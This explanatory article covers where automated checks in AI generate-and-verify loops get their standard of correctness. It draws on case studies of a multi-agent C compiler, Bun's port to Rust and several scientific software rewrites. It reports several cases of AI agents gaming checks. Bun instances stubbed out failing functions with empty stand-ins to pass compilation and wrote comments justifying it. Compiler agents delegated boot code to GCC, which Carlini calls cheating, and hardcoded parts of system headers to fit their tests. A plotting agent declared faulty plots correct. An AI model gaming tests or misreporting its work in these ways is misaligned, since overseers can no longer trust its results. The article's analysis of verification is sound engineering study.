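# Automated checks in AI generate-and-verify loops: where the standard of correctness comes from

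## What the check does in a generate-and-verify loop

In a generate-and-verify loop, an AI model proposes a solution to a problem, an automated check accepts or rejects it, and the verdict guides the next attempt. The check, which some writers call a "verifier", can be a suite of software tests, a comparison with an older program's output, a proof checker, or a second model with a marking scheme. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, routinely work in such loops, and researchers use the same method in science, mathematics and medicine.

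An automated check means that nobody has to read every attempt. But the result is only as correct as the check, which has to contain some statement of what "correct" means in the field.

### One pass through the loop

Sion and April (2026) ran a small generate-and-verify loop in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ten written requirements for a simple service (document storage with payments, room booking or equipment loans) and a few ready-made tests. The model wrote a program and some tests of its own. The harness, which is the software around the model, ran both sets of tests and returned the results. The model then revised its work and the harness ran the tests again, for at most five rounds.

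In a generate-and-verify loop, a model proposes an output, an automated check evaluates it and returns a verdict, and the model revises the output until the loop stops. Bigger loops have more rounds and more agents but follow the same steps. If the budget runs out before an output passes, the failure is visible to everyone. When an output does pass, the loop ends with a claim that the work is finished, so the check has served as an acceptance test.

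Verdicts differ a good deal in how much information they give the model. In the experiment in *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to rebuild a web data table in a different programming framework, with the original table as their reference implementation (an existing trusted program whose behaviour is the standard for the new one). The check returned only the name of each test and whether it passed. In a later stage of their study, Sion and April returned more: the input that caused the failure, what the program did with it, and which requirement that behaviour broke. They held back the test code because a builder that can read the tests can tailor its program to them.

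In long loops, hardly anyone sees the individual verdicts. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working through nearly 2,000 sessions without active human intervention. Automated checks provided whatever hour-to-hour supervision those agents had.

So far the verdict has served as feedback to an agent that is still working. It has two other uses, selection and reward in training. In selection, the model makes many separate attempts, and the check determines which to keep. CodeT, a method Sion and April mention, ranks candidate programs by how well they agree with tests that a model generated. In training, the verdict becomes a number, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the accepted ones become more likely.

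A mistaken verdict does different harm in each case. As feedback, it spoils one piece of work. In selection, every extra attempt is another chance for a wrong solution to pass. In training, the model can learn whatever habit led to the undeserved pass and carry it into later tasks. Sion and April argue that feedback and reward differ little, because once passing the tests ends the loop, the tests act as a reward even without any weight updates.

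### The test oracle problem

A software test has an input and a test oracle, which determines the correct output. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, and Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the research that followed in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). They complain that nearly four decades of work on automating the search for inputs had produced significant advances, but none that helps decide whether the program's response to an input is correct. For example, a machine can try thousands of invoices overnight, but knowing what tax each invoice should carry requires a source outside the program.

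The obvious source is a specification, a written statement of what a solution must do. Of the 694 publications that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 deal with oracles that come from formal specifications, though they also observe that practitioners do not often write specifications. Testers without a specification fall back on an earlier version of the program, a second version that another team wrote independently, or general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always an error. When none of that is enough, a person decides, using informal expectations, norms and knowledge of the domain. Domain correctness is what counts as right by the facts, conventions and purposes of a field, whether or not anyone has written it down, and usually a person has to judge it.

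Language models have made test inputs, already the easier half of a test to produce, even easier to write. In *Nexus* (2025), Huang, Du and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to write complete tests from descriptions of programming exercises, then traced the cause of each faulty test by hand. On the six benchmarks with a full breakdown, between 80% and 91% of the faults were in the expected output and the rest were in the input. These are shares of the faulty tests, not of all tests, and they come from a weak model. Agents also sometimes leave out the harder half, the check on the output. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026), a study of the test code that coding agents submit to software projects, found that the share of new test files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent.

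An oracle can be wrong in two directions, for which Barr and colleagues give exact definitions. Let D be the oracle, and let G be the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. For any behaviour *a* of the program:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is correct.

A check is unsound if it accepts a wrong solution (a false accept) and incomplete if it rejects a right one (a false reject). Rejecting everything guarantees soundness and accepting everything guarantees completeness, but in general no oracle has both properties. An oracle is also defined as a partial function, meaning that it gives no verdict on some behaviours. Real test suites don't check most of what a program might do.

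False rejects do harm in a loop because the model receives an instruction to repair something that works. Sion and April produced a batch of them by accident. Their harness called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the reference implementation. They had first counted 323 tests from their model-based verifiers as invalid, and this defect accounted for 282 of them. In one run the builder replied that the errors came from the way the harness called the tests and left its correct program alone, though a more compliant model might have changed it.

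### A worked example: tax on an invoice

An invoice has three lines of 0.33 each and a tax of 10%. One program computes the tax on each line, rounds 0.033 to 0.03, and adds the three results to get 0.09. Another adds the lines first to get 0.99, computes the tax on that total, and rounds 0.099 to 0.10.

Neither program crashes or contains an arithmetic error, and a reviewer who read either one alone would probably approve it. Which one is correct depends on the rounding rule that applies to this invoice, and the code doesn't include that rule.

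If a tool writes a test by running the first program and recording its output, the test expects 0.09 and the first program passes. A test written the same way from the second program expects 0.10, and the second program passes too. Established test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop work this way, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains, so they treat the code as correct. Such a test can detect when a later edit changes the result, but it can't show whether the original result was right.

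Adding more test inputs helps only partly. Both methods give the same tax on an invoice with a single line or with lines that are all round amounts, so both programs would pass a large suite of such examples. Running the two programs side by side on random invoices would quickly expose the disagreement, but it wouldn't show which program to fix. Tolerance is the largest difference from the reference that still counts as agreement, and a loose one hides the problem again. A tolerance of 0.01, which may look like a sensible allowance for rounding, passes both answers here, even though the two methods give 3.00 and 3.30 on an invoice with a hundred such lines.

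Suppose the rule in force is to round the total. A test that expects 0.09 then wrongly accepts the first program and wrongly rejects the second, and a loop built on that test will steer a correct program towards the wrong answer. Somebody who knows the rule can fix this by adding one sentence to the specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the general point that when a specification omits a case or permits the wrong thing, comparing the program with that specification cannot reveal the error. Only whoever owns the requirement can decide what the correct behaviour is.

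### Can a model supply its own standard?

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight projects in which scientists used coding agents on research software. The agents did best when the contributors could compare results with an external reference, and the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that the work was complete. This supports a milder version of the claim that a model cannot supply its own standard of correctness, so people have to put the standard into the check. Three different reasons could explain such a finding, and people who defend the strong claim tend to treat them as one.

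The model may lack the information it needs. In the invoice example, no amount of skill would recover the rounding rule from the code. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) reports something similar from a hand inspection of 16 outputs by StarCoder and GPT-4o, both now old models. Given only the opening part of a test, the models lacked details of methods, arguments and expected outputs, so they guessed. Newer models guess better, but they still have to guess when a fact is in neither their context nor their training data.

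Or the model has the information and makes the same mistake twice, once in the work and once in the check. This is a question of independence, the degree to which errors in the check are unrelated to errors in the work. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair, so that the same check can be independent of one builder and not of another, and he writes it as a formula. Let b(x) be the probability that the builder makes an error on task x, and t(x) the probability that the check misses the error if it is there. If no further link connects the two once the task is fixed, the share of tasks on which an error gets through is

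P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over tasks and Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. Say the builder errs on 10% of tasks and the check misses 10% of errors. If the difficult tasks for one are unrelated to the difficult tasks for the other, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. If both fail on exactly the same tasks, perhaps the ones with an ambiguous requirement, the figure is 10%, and the check has caught nothing. The average rates are identical in the two situations, so testing the builder and the check separately would not tell them apart. Ghanem's article is conceptual and contains no experiment of its own, but the mechanism is older than language models: he cites Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently by people failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. Studies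 of models that test their own code have found the same kind of overlap.

The remaining reason is that repeated optimisation finds the gaps in a check, even without ignorance or a shared misreading. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass the visible tests than meet the specification, and nothing in a loop that stops at the first pass favours the programs that meet it. If the only tax test is the three-line invoice, a program that always returns 0.10 will pass. Enough attempts under enough pressure will produce such a program without any intent to cheat.

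Each problem has a different remedy. Missing information calls for a better specification, and a shared mistake calls for a check from another source. Gaps in the tests call for more tests, or for held-out tests, which the model can't see or run while it works. A model that knew every tax code would no longer lack information, but it could still exploit a weak test.

There is also a good case that a model could write a better check than its own first attempt at the work would suggest. Models' training data covers much of what experts know, very likely including the published guidance on rounding tax. Li and colleagues say current systems have significant domain knowledge in many scientific fields. One of their eight projects, HI.SIM, went ahead with essentially no human intervention after the first prompt, according to its contributors, though Li and colleagues did not independently reproduce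 this. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but multiplying them to check takes a moment. On some tasks, models are likewise better at grading answers than at producing them. The case depends on this advantage holding widely enough.

Sion and April's results also tend to support this. The builder's final program passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so they did not find the gap between visible and hidden success that they had set out to measure. When models wrote tests without access to the builder's conversation, only 0.7% to 2.3% of those tests contained a genuinely wrong expectation. Other models had also written the specifications and hidden tests for two of the three services.

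These were small programs with precise requirements, however, and no outside body, such as a tax authority, sets the rules for a fictional room-booking service. The service is correct if it does what its specification requires, so the model never needed a fact about the world that the specification left out. In the document service, Sion and April had deliberately left some points open. A fresh instance of the builder's own model read the specification before it saw any code, and in 7 of 10 runs it asked how the service should treat capital letters outside the basic English alphabet. It did not ask in any run whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which was Sion and April's own example of an open question.

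## A C compiler built by agents against test suites and GCC

A C compiler is a far larger program than a room-booking service, and other people decided long ago what it has to do. It translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. A published standard defines C, but developers of large projects such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also rely on the extensions and behavior of GCC, the compiler they have used for decades. John Regehr (2026), a compiler researcher whose group builds testing tools, quotes George Necula, who expected to write a program that reads C in two weeks and was still fixing bugs a year later. Necula blamed obscure parts of the language and programs like Linux, whose developers had ignored the standard.

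In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published an account of building a C compiler with 16 agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote it in the programming language Rust, with no internet access and only Rust's standard library. Over two weeks they read 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors.

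No agent managed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system forced the second to choose another. After each task the agent merged its changes, and the harness started a new session with no memory of the old one. The agents had instructions to keep going until the program was perfect, so they needed a way to find out what was still wrong with it.

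### Where the standard came from

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback. He collected existing compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", a set of awkward C programs. He also wrote build scripts and verifiers for open-source projects. Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the project's README, describes the simple format of the tests in the agents' repository. Each test contains a C program, its expected output and its expected exit code. The harness compiles and runs the program, then compares the results. These tests can require an exact match, whereas tests of numerical software usually need a tolerance.

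Passing small tests did not show that a compiler could handle large programs. Carlini had tried the same project with the earlier Opus 4.5, which produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but could not compile any large real project. A small test usually exercises one feature of C, while a database combines many. Real projects also come with their own tests, which are a second source of human knowledge. For example, PostgreSQL's developers wrote its 237 regression tests to check the database, but if a compiler mistranslates the database, some of those tests are likely to fail. According to Anthropic, the new compiler's build of PostgreSQL passes them all.

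A lack of information about compilers explains little of why the agents needed tests. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, the main alternative to GCC, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He concluded that the training data included the source code of GCC and LLVM, and that Claude had effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. Despite this training, the agents made mistakes that somebody else's expected outputs exposed.

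Carlini also watched for errors that the existing tests missed and wrote new tests for each kind. Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones frequently, so he added continuous integration, which automatically runs the tests on every proposed change, and enforced it strictly enough that a change could not break working code. One critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* took this as proof that the project still depended on an engineer who kept redesigning the tests. That seems fair, though the engineer was working on the checks and not on the compiler. Even with these checks, new features and fixes still often broke something else when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last weaknesses.

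### Finding the faulty file with GCC

The work was easy to divide while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent took a different small project. The Linux kernel could not be divided this way, because it either works or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes.

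Carlini's solution was to build kernels with two compilers. A kernel consists of many source files, which a compiler translates one at a time before another program, the linker, joins the results. Files from different compilers can go into the same kernel as long as both compilers follow the same conventions. The method works like this:

1. The harness picks a random minority of the files for the new compiler and compiles the rest with GCC.
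2. It links everything and tests whether the kernel works.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler handled those files well enough to pass, and the fault must lie elsewhere.
4. If the kernel fails, the harness recompiles some of the chosen files with GCC and tests again, to narrow down the cause.

If the new compiler has translated 1,024 files and exactly one is faulty, ten tests can find it. The first test recompiles 512 of the files with GCC. If the kernel now works, the faulty file is among those 512; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the number of files that could be faulty, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Replacing one file at a time could take about a thousand tests.

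Halving also works with several faulty files, provided each one breaks the kernel by itself. The search then ends at one of them, and which one depends on the starting files. Agents that start from different random selections therefore tend to find different bugs, which let all 16 work in parallel again.

The test was whether the kernel worked, and GCC was used to rule out most of the files as the cause of a failure. GCC's machine code was not the standard, because two correct compilers can translate the same file into quite different instructions, and a line-by-line comparison would often reject correct code. In the invoice example, two programs disagreed and nothing in the code showed which was right. Here, people had been running kernels compiled with GCC for decades, so when a mixed kernel failed, it was reasonable to blame the new compiler. The weakness of this method is that it misses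 errors in any routine the kernel test never runs.

### When two files fail only together

After this worked, Carlini still had pairs of files that worked separately but failed together. He doesn't give an example, but a memory limit could cause this. The kernel has a small, fixed amount of memory for functions that call each other. If the new compiler's version of each function needs somewhat more of it than GCC's, there might be room for the new version of either function but not both.

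Halving cannot find such a pair. Once the two files land in different halves, each half works when GCC compiles the other, and the search has no failing half to continue with. Carlini turned to delta debugging, which handles this case by cutting the set into smaller pieces and removing one piece at a time. If the failure remains, the piece was irrelevant and can go. If the failure disappears, the piece has to stay. The main steps look like this for eight files, of which 2 and 7 fail only together:

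| Files from the new compiler | Kernel | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | works | neither half fails alone, so try smaller pieces |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | works | |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | works | keep 1 and 2 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | fails | drop 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | fails | drop 5 and 6 |
| 2, 7, 8 | fails | drop 1 |
| 7, 8 | works | keep 2 |
| 2, 8 | works | keep 7 |
| 2, 7 | fails | drop 8 |

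The search stops when removing any one of the remaining files would make the kernel work. It takes more tests than halving, and in bad cases many more, but it doesn't require knowing in advance how many files are involved.

### Test output for an agent

Carlini had to keep reminding himself that a model would be reading the test results. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and thousands of lines of test output would leave less room for the code. His harness therefore prints only a few lines and writes the details to log files. It puts the word ERROR and the reason for each failure on the same line, so an agent can find them with grep, a command that prints the lines containing a given word. The harness also calculates the totals so the agents don't have to. Because each session starts with no memory, Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the state of the project for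 later sessions.

Claude also has no sense of elapsed time, and Carlini found that it would spend hours running tests. He gave the harness a fast mode that runs a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent keeps the same sample from run to run, but the samples differ between agents. Because an agent's sample is fixed, a test that passed before and fails now points to the agent's latest change. If the sample changed between runs, a new failure might only come from an old bug that earlier samples had missed.

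Because the agents run different samples of the tests, together they cover more of the suite than any one agent does. If 16 agents each draw 10% of the tests independently, the chance that no agent draws a given test is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so roughly four-fifths of the tests are in use at any time. If each agent draws only 1%, about 15% of the tests are in use, and the project depends much more on full runs.

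### What the compiler got past its tests

The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the test suites, and it could build QEMU, FFmpeg, SQLite and the game Doom. But even with every optimisation switched on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation switched off, although Carlini had given one agent the job of improving the code's efficiency. Tests that compare printed text cannot detect this problem, because a slow program prints the same text as a fast one.

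*Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), by a developer who blogs as shbhmrzd, examines the machine code. For a function that adds two numbers, GCC at its highest setting needs one instruction for the sum and one to return. The new compiler first copied both numbers from the processor's registers into memory and then loaded them back. It also kept a message from a block of code that could never run. The printed results still matched GCC's, including in edge cases of decimal arithmetic. The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, reports that an optimisation meant to compute a repeated expression only once had no effect on the machine code for a few test programs, a fault that tests of printed output cannot detect.

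The same review found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record of values, although the C standard requires an error message. The Shape of Code attributes this to the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles, but the tests may be equally responsible. In the repository's test format, the harness compiles a program, runs it and compares the output, so no test can check that the compiler rejects an invalid program. Free tests already exist for the 80 clauses of the standard that require an error message, so closing this gap would take little work.

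x86 processors start in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the boot code that runs in it. The new compiler's version came to over 60 kilobytes, so the agents had the compiler call GCC for this part. Carlini calls this cheating, although a test that only checks whether the kernel boots would still pass. His objection rests on a requirement outside that test. The compiler should do the whole job itself, as it does for ARM and RISC-V.

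Lattner's review deals with the design, which no test measured. He was impressed overall and compared the compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he also saw signs that the agents had aimed to pass tests where a person would have built something more general. According to Lattner, the optimiser reads assembly code back in as text instead of using the compiler's internal representation of the program, and the parser recovers badly from errors. He was most worried about the handling of system headers, the files that describe an operating system's standard functions for C programs. The compiler apparently had the parts its tests needed written directly into it instead of reading those files, so he expected it to generalise poorly.

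Users reported a related problem in one of the first GitHub issues, *Hello world does not compile*. Commenters on Hacker News said the compiler failed because the standard headers were not where it looked for them. Building Linux would not have exposed this, because the kernel supplies its own headers. The other projects do use the standard headers, but presumably the agents always built them on machines with the headers in the expected place.

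### Testing it on random programs

Outsiders then tested the compiler on random C programs generated by Csmith and YARPGen, both from Regehr's group. YARPGen can compute the value its program should print, but Csmith can't, so its users rely on differential testing. They compile the same program with two compilers, or with one compiler at two optimisation settings, and compare how the compiled versions behave. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. In results posted on the project's GitHub page, the new compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, which are high rates given that it passes 99% of its test suites.

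In Regehr's own loop, YARPGen found a program that the compiler mistranslated, and a tool called C-Vise cut it down to a few lines by repeatedly removing pieces and retesting. OpenAI's coding agent Codex then fixed the bug and added a test for it. One bug involved conversions to a smaller number type. Storing 256 in 8 bits gives 0, but the compiler's code for simplifying conditions didn't account for such changes in value, so it could treat a false condition as true. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no further mistranslations, and neither did a similar run with Csmith.

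Regehr gave Codex no guidance beyond the shortened programs and two reference compilers, GCC and LLVM. Codex went badly wrong once, on a shortened program with undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no requirements. Two correct compilers may disagree about such a program, so the supposed failure was a false reject. Regehr noticed and discarded Codex's fix, but an unattended loop might have kept it. Test suites that people write can also contain wrong expectations.

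This result is some evidence against Lattner's prediction. Regehr had thought it quite possible that the agents had fitted the compiler so closely to its tests that no reasonable number of fixes would make it work on C in general. Eleven fixes were enough for the part of C that the two generators cover. He still expects more bugs outside that part, and a generator can stop finding bugs because its programs resemble each other.

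GCC has bugs of its own. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), which Regehr co-wrote, reported that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. RISE, an open-source software project, still runs both generators against GCC and finds bugs that GCC's own test suite misses. GCC can still serve as a reference if its bugs differ from the new compiler's. Regehr describes the 11 bugs as basic misreadings of C, of a kind he doesn't think his group ever found in GCC, so the overlap is probably small. But if Claude did translate parts of GCC into Rust, it could have copied a bug that a comparison with GCC would never show.

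### Porting Bun with its existing tests

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to convert Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He ran up to 64 instances at once, and the work cost around $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

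Carlini had to assemble his tests from many places, but Sumner already had a suite that described the program he wanted. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and exercise Bun from the outside, so they also work on a version in another language. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only after the whole suite had passed on six platforms and he had checked by hand that the tests actually ran. He reports that the port skipped or deleted none of them. The Zig code served as a second reference. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes in it.

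In an earlier, weaker check, Sumner asked for all the parts to compile. Some instances passed it by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, and they wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

The full suite still missed 19 regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, an assertion is an ordinary function call, so the code inside it always runs. The Rust version put a necessary step inside a type of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, so the step was removed too. Another regression came from a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272.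 Some real projects exceeded that limit, but evidently no test did.

The suite also produced at least one false reject. A test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the old version ran out of memory for nested calls at that depth. The Rust version needed less of that memory and could read the file, so it failed the test.

Anthropic has used the Rust version in its coding tool Claude Code since June, and Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found the unreleased version number in his copy. Carlini's compiler came with a README warning not to use it. The tests don't fully explain this difference, since Sumner had a newer model, eight times the budget and a working program to copy, and he watched the agents for most of the 11 days.

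## Scientific programs rewritten to match an older program

Scientists who port an old program usually have a working original to compare with, as Sumner did with Bun. But most scientific programs produce numbers, and two correct versions can differ in the last decimal places or return different but equally good answers, so somebody has to decide which differences count as errors.

The field report by Li and colleagues, which OpenAI published in July 2026, describes how several groups made that decision. Most of its eight projects come from biology, and they range from updating how one library installs to rewriting whole programs in another language. Li and colleagues gathered the accounts after the work was over, from contributors who had followed no common protocol and reported their own results. Li and colleagues call the cases a narrow, selected view, and failed projects were unlikely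 to be included.

OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. According to the announcement that accompanied the report by Li and colleagues, five of the eight projects used only Codex, and three used it with Anthropic's Claude Code. But the account of one project, rustar-aligner, mentions only Claude Code.

In seven of the eight projects, people defined the standard of success and judged whether the work met it. The exception is HI.SIM, where the agent built its own checks. Li and colleagues had asked every contributor to describe the human's role in steering, testing and validation, so the count of seven is weaker evidence than it looks. The details of what went wrong in each project are more informative.

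### Matching the STAR aligner

RNA sequencing machines read short fragments of the RNA in a sample. An aligner finds where in the genome each fragment, or read, came from, and researchers count the reads per gene to see which genes are active. STAR, one of the most widely used aligners, has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and its development seems to have stopped.

James Ferguson and contributors from two bioinformatics communities, scverse and nf-core, used Claude Code to write a replacement in Rust, rustar-aligner. They wanted laboratories to be able to swap it in without changing anything else. STAR's output was therefore the standard, and the team ran both programs on the same 10,000 yeast reads with the same settings. For each read they compared:

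- its position in the genome
- the string that records which letters match, which are extra and which are missing
- the mapping quality, a number for the aligner's confidence in the position
- the number of places where the read fits
- for paired reads, which come from the two ends of one fragment, whether they landed in a consistent arrangement

The appendix gives a "tie-adjusted" agreement of 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for pairs. Ties occur because genomes contain repeated stretches, so some reads fit several places equally well and an aligner has to pick one as the main position. According to scverse's *STAR compatibility*, before any adjustment the programs agreed on the position of 96.5% of single reads and disagreed on 313. In 299 of those cases, both had found the same set of places but picked different ones, partly because they use different random number generators. Without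 these ties, 8,611 of 8,627 reads agree, which gives the 99.815% figure.

The adjustment is reasonable. Nothing in the read shows which copy it came from, so counting ties as errors would produce false rejects, and an agent would waste time trying to imitate a random number generator. But the decision required knowledge of aligners, and the headline figure depends on it. Li and colleagues leave the adjustment out of their summary table, and The Decoder's press account, *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, omits it too. The paired counts have a smaller problem, since scverse lists 16,284 matches out of 16,306, which is 99.865%, not 99.883%. The lower figure belongs to an earlier version of the program, so presumably nobody updated the counts.

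### Tracing single reads past 90%

The agents reached about 90% agreement with the older program and then stalled. Several bugs affected the same reads, so fixing any one of them made the test results worse, and the agents then undid the fix. For example, suppose one bug lowers an alignment's score by 2 and another raises it by 2. The errors cancel, and the read is placed correctly. Fixing only one bug moves the read to the wrong place and lowers the agreement.

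Carlini's rule that no change may break working code would have kept these agents at 90%. Ferguson's team had to let the score fall for a while, and they needed better information than a percentage. They allowed the agent to add debugging output to both STAR and the new program, then follow one read at a time through both. The first step where the two programs differed showed where the bug was, so the agent could fix the bugs one by one.

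One recurring mistake was writing `>=` where STAR has `>`. For example, in a loop that keeps the best candidate so far, `>` keeps the earlier of two equal candidates and `>=` keeps the later one. The results differ only when two scores are equal, so most reads don't reveal the error. The agent also based decisions on parts of STAR's code that are for long reads and never run for short ones. With the tracing in place, editing this code did not change the output, so the agent had to look elsewhere.

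Despite the high agreement, the program wasn't ready to use. The contributors found more defects when they tried it in nf-core/rnaseq, a standard sequence of programs that many laboratories run on RNA data. The new aligner put some unmapped reads in the wrong category. It left out fields that Salmon, a later program in the sequence, uses to estimate gene activity, which made those estimates worse. It also added 33 to every quality score (the sequencing machine's confidence in a letter), which roughly doubled the average score. Text files add 33 so that each score can be stored as a printable character, but the binary format that the aligner writes needs the plain number.

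The comparison of yeast reads could not have caught the wrong quality scores, because they were not among the five fields it compared. The team had chosen fields that describe an alignment, a natural choice for testing an aligner. Yeast is also an easy test, because STAR's speciality is reads that span a splice, where the cell has cut a piece out of the RNA, and few yeast genes have splices.

### Old weights and real data

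MHCflurry is a neural network that predicts which fragments of a protein a cell will display to the immune system, and researchers use it in work on cancer vaccines. It ran on an old version of TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks. Between January and March 2026, Claude Code and Codex moved it to another library, PyTorch, taking turns writing and reviewing the code. They changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files.

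The contributors compared the two versions on 315 combinations of a protein fragment and an allele, a variant of the human gene that affects which fragments a cell displays. Every predicted quantity had to agree within a very small tolerance. The new version could load the old network's weights, the numbers it had learned in training, without changing them. Any difference beyond rounding therefore had to come from the code. Training involves chance, so two separately trained networks would have differed even if both programs were perfect, and the tolerance would have had to be wide enough to cover that.

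The differences came from small details such as the default padding at the edges of an input. A contributor had tried the same migration in early 2025 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but gave up after porting one component. He now thinks the models were the main obstacle. The old program and its weights already existed then, so a good reference was not enough without a capable model. The contributors report that even with later models, a person had to do a great deal of questioning and checking to make the predictions match.

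Ewels (2026), in *rewrites.bio*, describes a project that began much faster. He asked an agent to rewrite a quality-control tool for RNA data in Rust, a language he had never written. The output matched the original tool's within an hour, and by the end of the weekend he had a working beta of what became RustQC, covering 15 quality-control steps. RustQC processes a dataset of 186 million reads in about 15 minutes, while the original tools take more than 15 hours when run one after another. According to the appendix, however, Ewels needed another month of close oversight before the output matched across many unusual cases.

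He ran the nf-core pipeline once with the original tools and once with RustQC, then compared the output files, down to the column names. Many problems appeared only in real data and only at realistic scale. Small tests can miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share *p* of reads, the chance that a test of 10,000 reads contains none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.03%. A clean result on 10,000 reads therefore can't rule out a fault at that rate, which would affect about 56,000 reads in a dataset of 186 million. Synthetic data can also miss faults, because whoever generates it includes only the kinds of error they have thought of.

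Ewels's account in the appendix mentions real data from several organisms. Seqera, which publishes RustQC, is more cautious in *AI & Provenance*, where it says that the benchmarks focus on human data and that nobody has formally validated RustQC on other organisms. Seqera also limits its claim to particular versions of the original tools, because a new release could change that tool's output.

### Plots that people had to look at

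Ferguson's kuva is a new scientific plotting library, so it had no older program to match. He wrote the first 11 plot types by hand, and agents helped extend the library to more than 60. Automated tests check a plot's numbers and structure, but not whether a reader can make sense of it. Ferguson found that the agent would declare a plot correct even when labels overlapped, an axis was wrong or an element was upside down.

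He dealt with this by making every test draw a plot, more than 900 in all, and looking at each one before a release. He concludes that agents cannot yet verify such work themselves. That may be out of date, because he used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may be better at examining images. But the agent's mistakes in svb, another of his projects, did not involve images.

A stored set of approved plots could at least show when a later change alters one of them. Somebody would still have to look at each new kind of plot once, to check that it is readable, before it could serve as a reference.

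### A cosmology solver with a 0.1% target

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver to meet a numerical target. This kind of program takes a few properties of the universe, such as the amount of dark matter, and predicts the statistical pattern in the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Cosmologists rely on two established solvers, CLASS and CAMB. The new one also had to be differentiable, meaning that it can calculate how its output changes when an input changes slightly. This makes it much faster to find the inputs that fit the observations.

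Claude worked for a few days, continually testing its code against CLASS. Mishra-Sharma thought a single agent, with helpers where needed, would suit the task better than a large team. Each stage of a solver depends on the one before, so a small error in calculating the early universe affects every later result. An agent can compare intermediate results with those of CLASS to narrow down where an error enters, as Carlini's agents used GCC to find a faulty file.

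Mishra-Sharma set the target at 0.1% because CLASS and CAMB typically agree to about that level. This is sensible, since it would be odd to reject a new program for differing by less than two trusted ones do. But the figure depends on the settings and on what is compared. Lesgourgues (2011), in *The Cosmic Linear Anisotropy Solving System (CLASS) III*, found gaps of about 0.7% at the largest angular scales and 0.1% at small ones, even with CAMB on settings used for precise work. Turning up CAMB's main accuracy controls further didn't help. He traced much of the gap to two numbers fixed inside CAMB. One set how many points CAMB used to sample the changing state of the early universe's gas, and raising it from 10,000 to about 100,000 made a large difference. With these and some further changes to the settings, the programs agreed to about 0.01%.

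The gap can be larger than 0.1% for other outputs, such as predictions of how matter clumps together. *Accelerating Large-Scale-Structure data analyses by emulating Boltzmann solvers and Lagrangian Perturbation Theory* (2021) reports that CLASS and CAMB mostly agree on these to 0.1%, but in some models differ by up to 1% at extreme scales, so a test that required 0.1% agreement with CLASS everywhere would reject CAMB.

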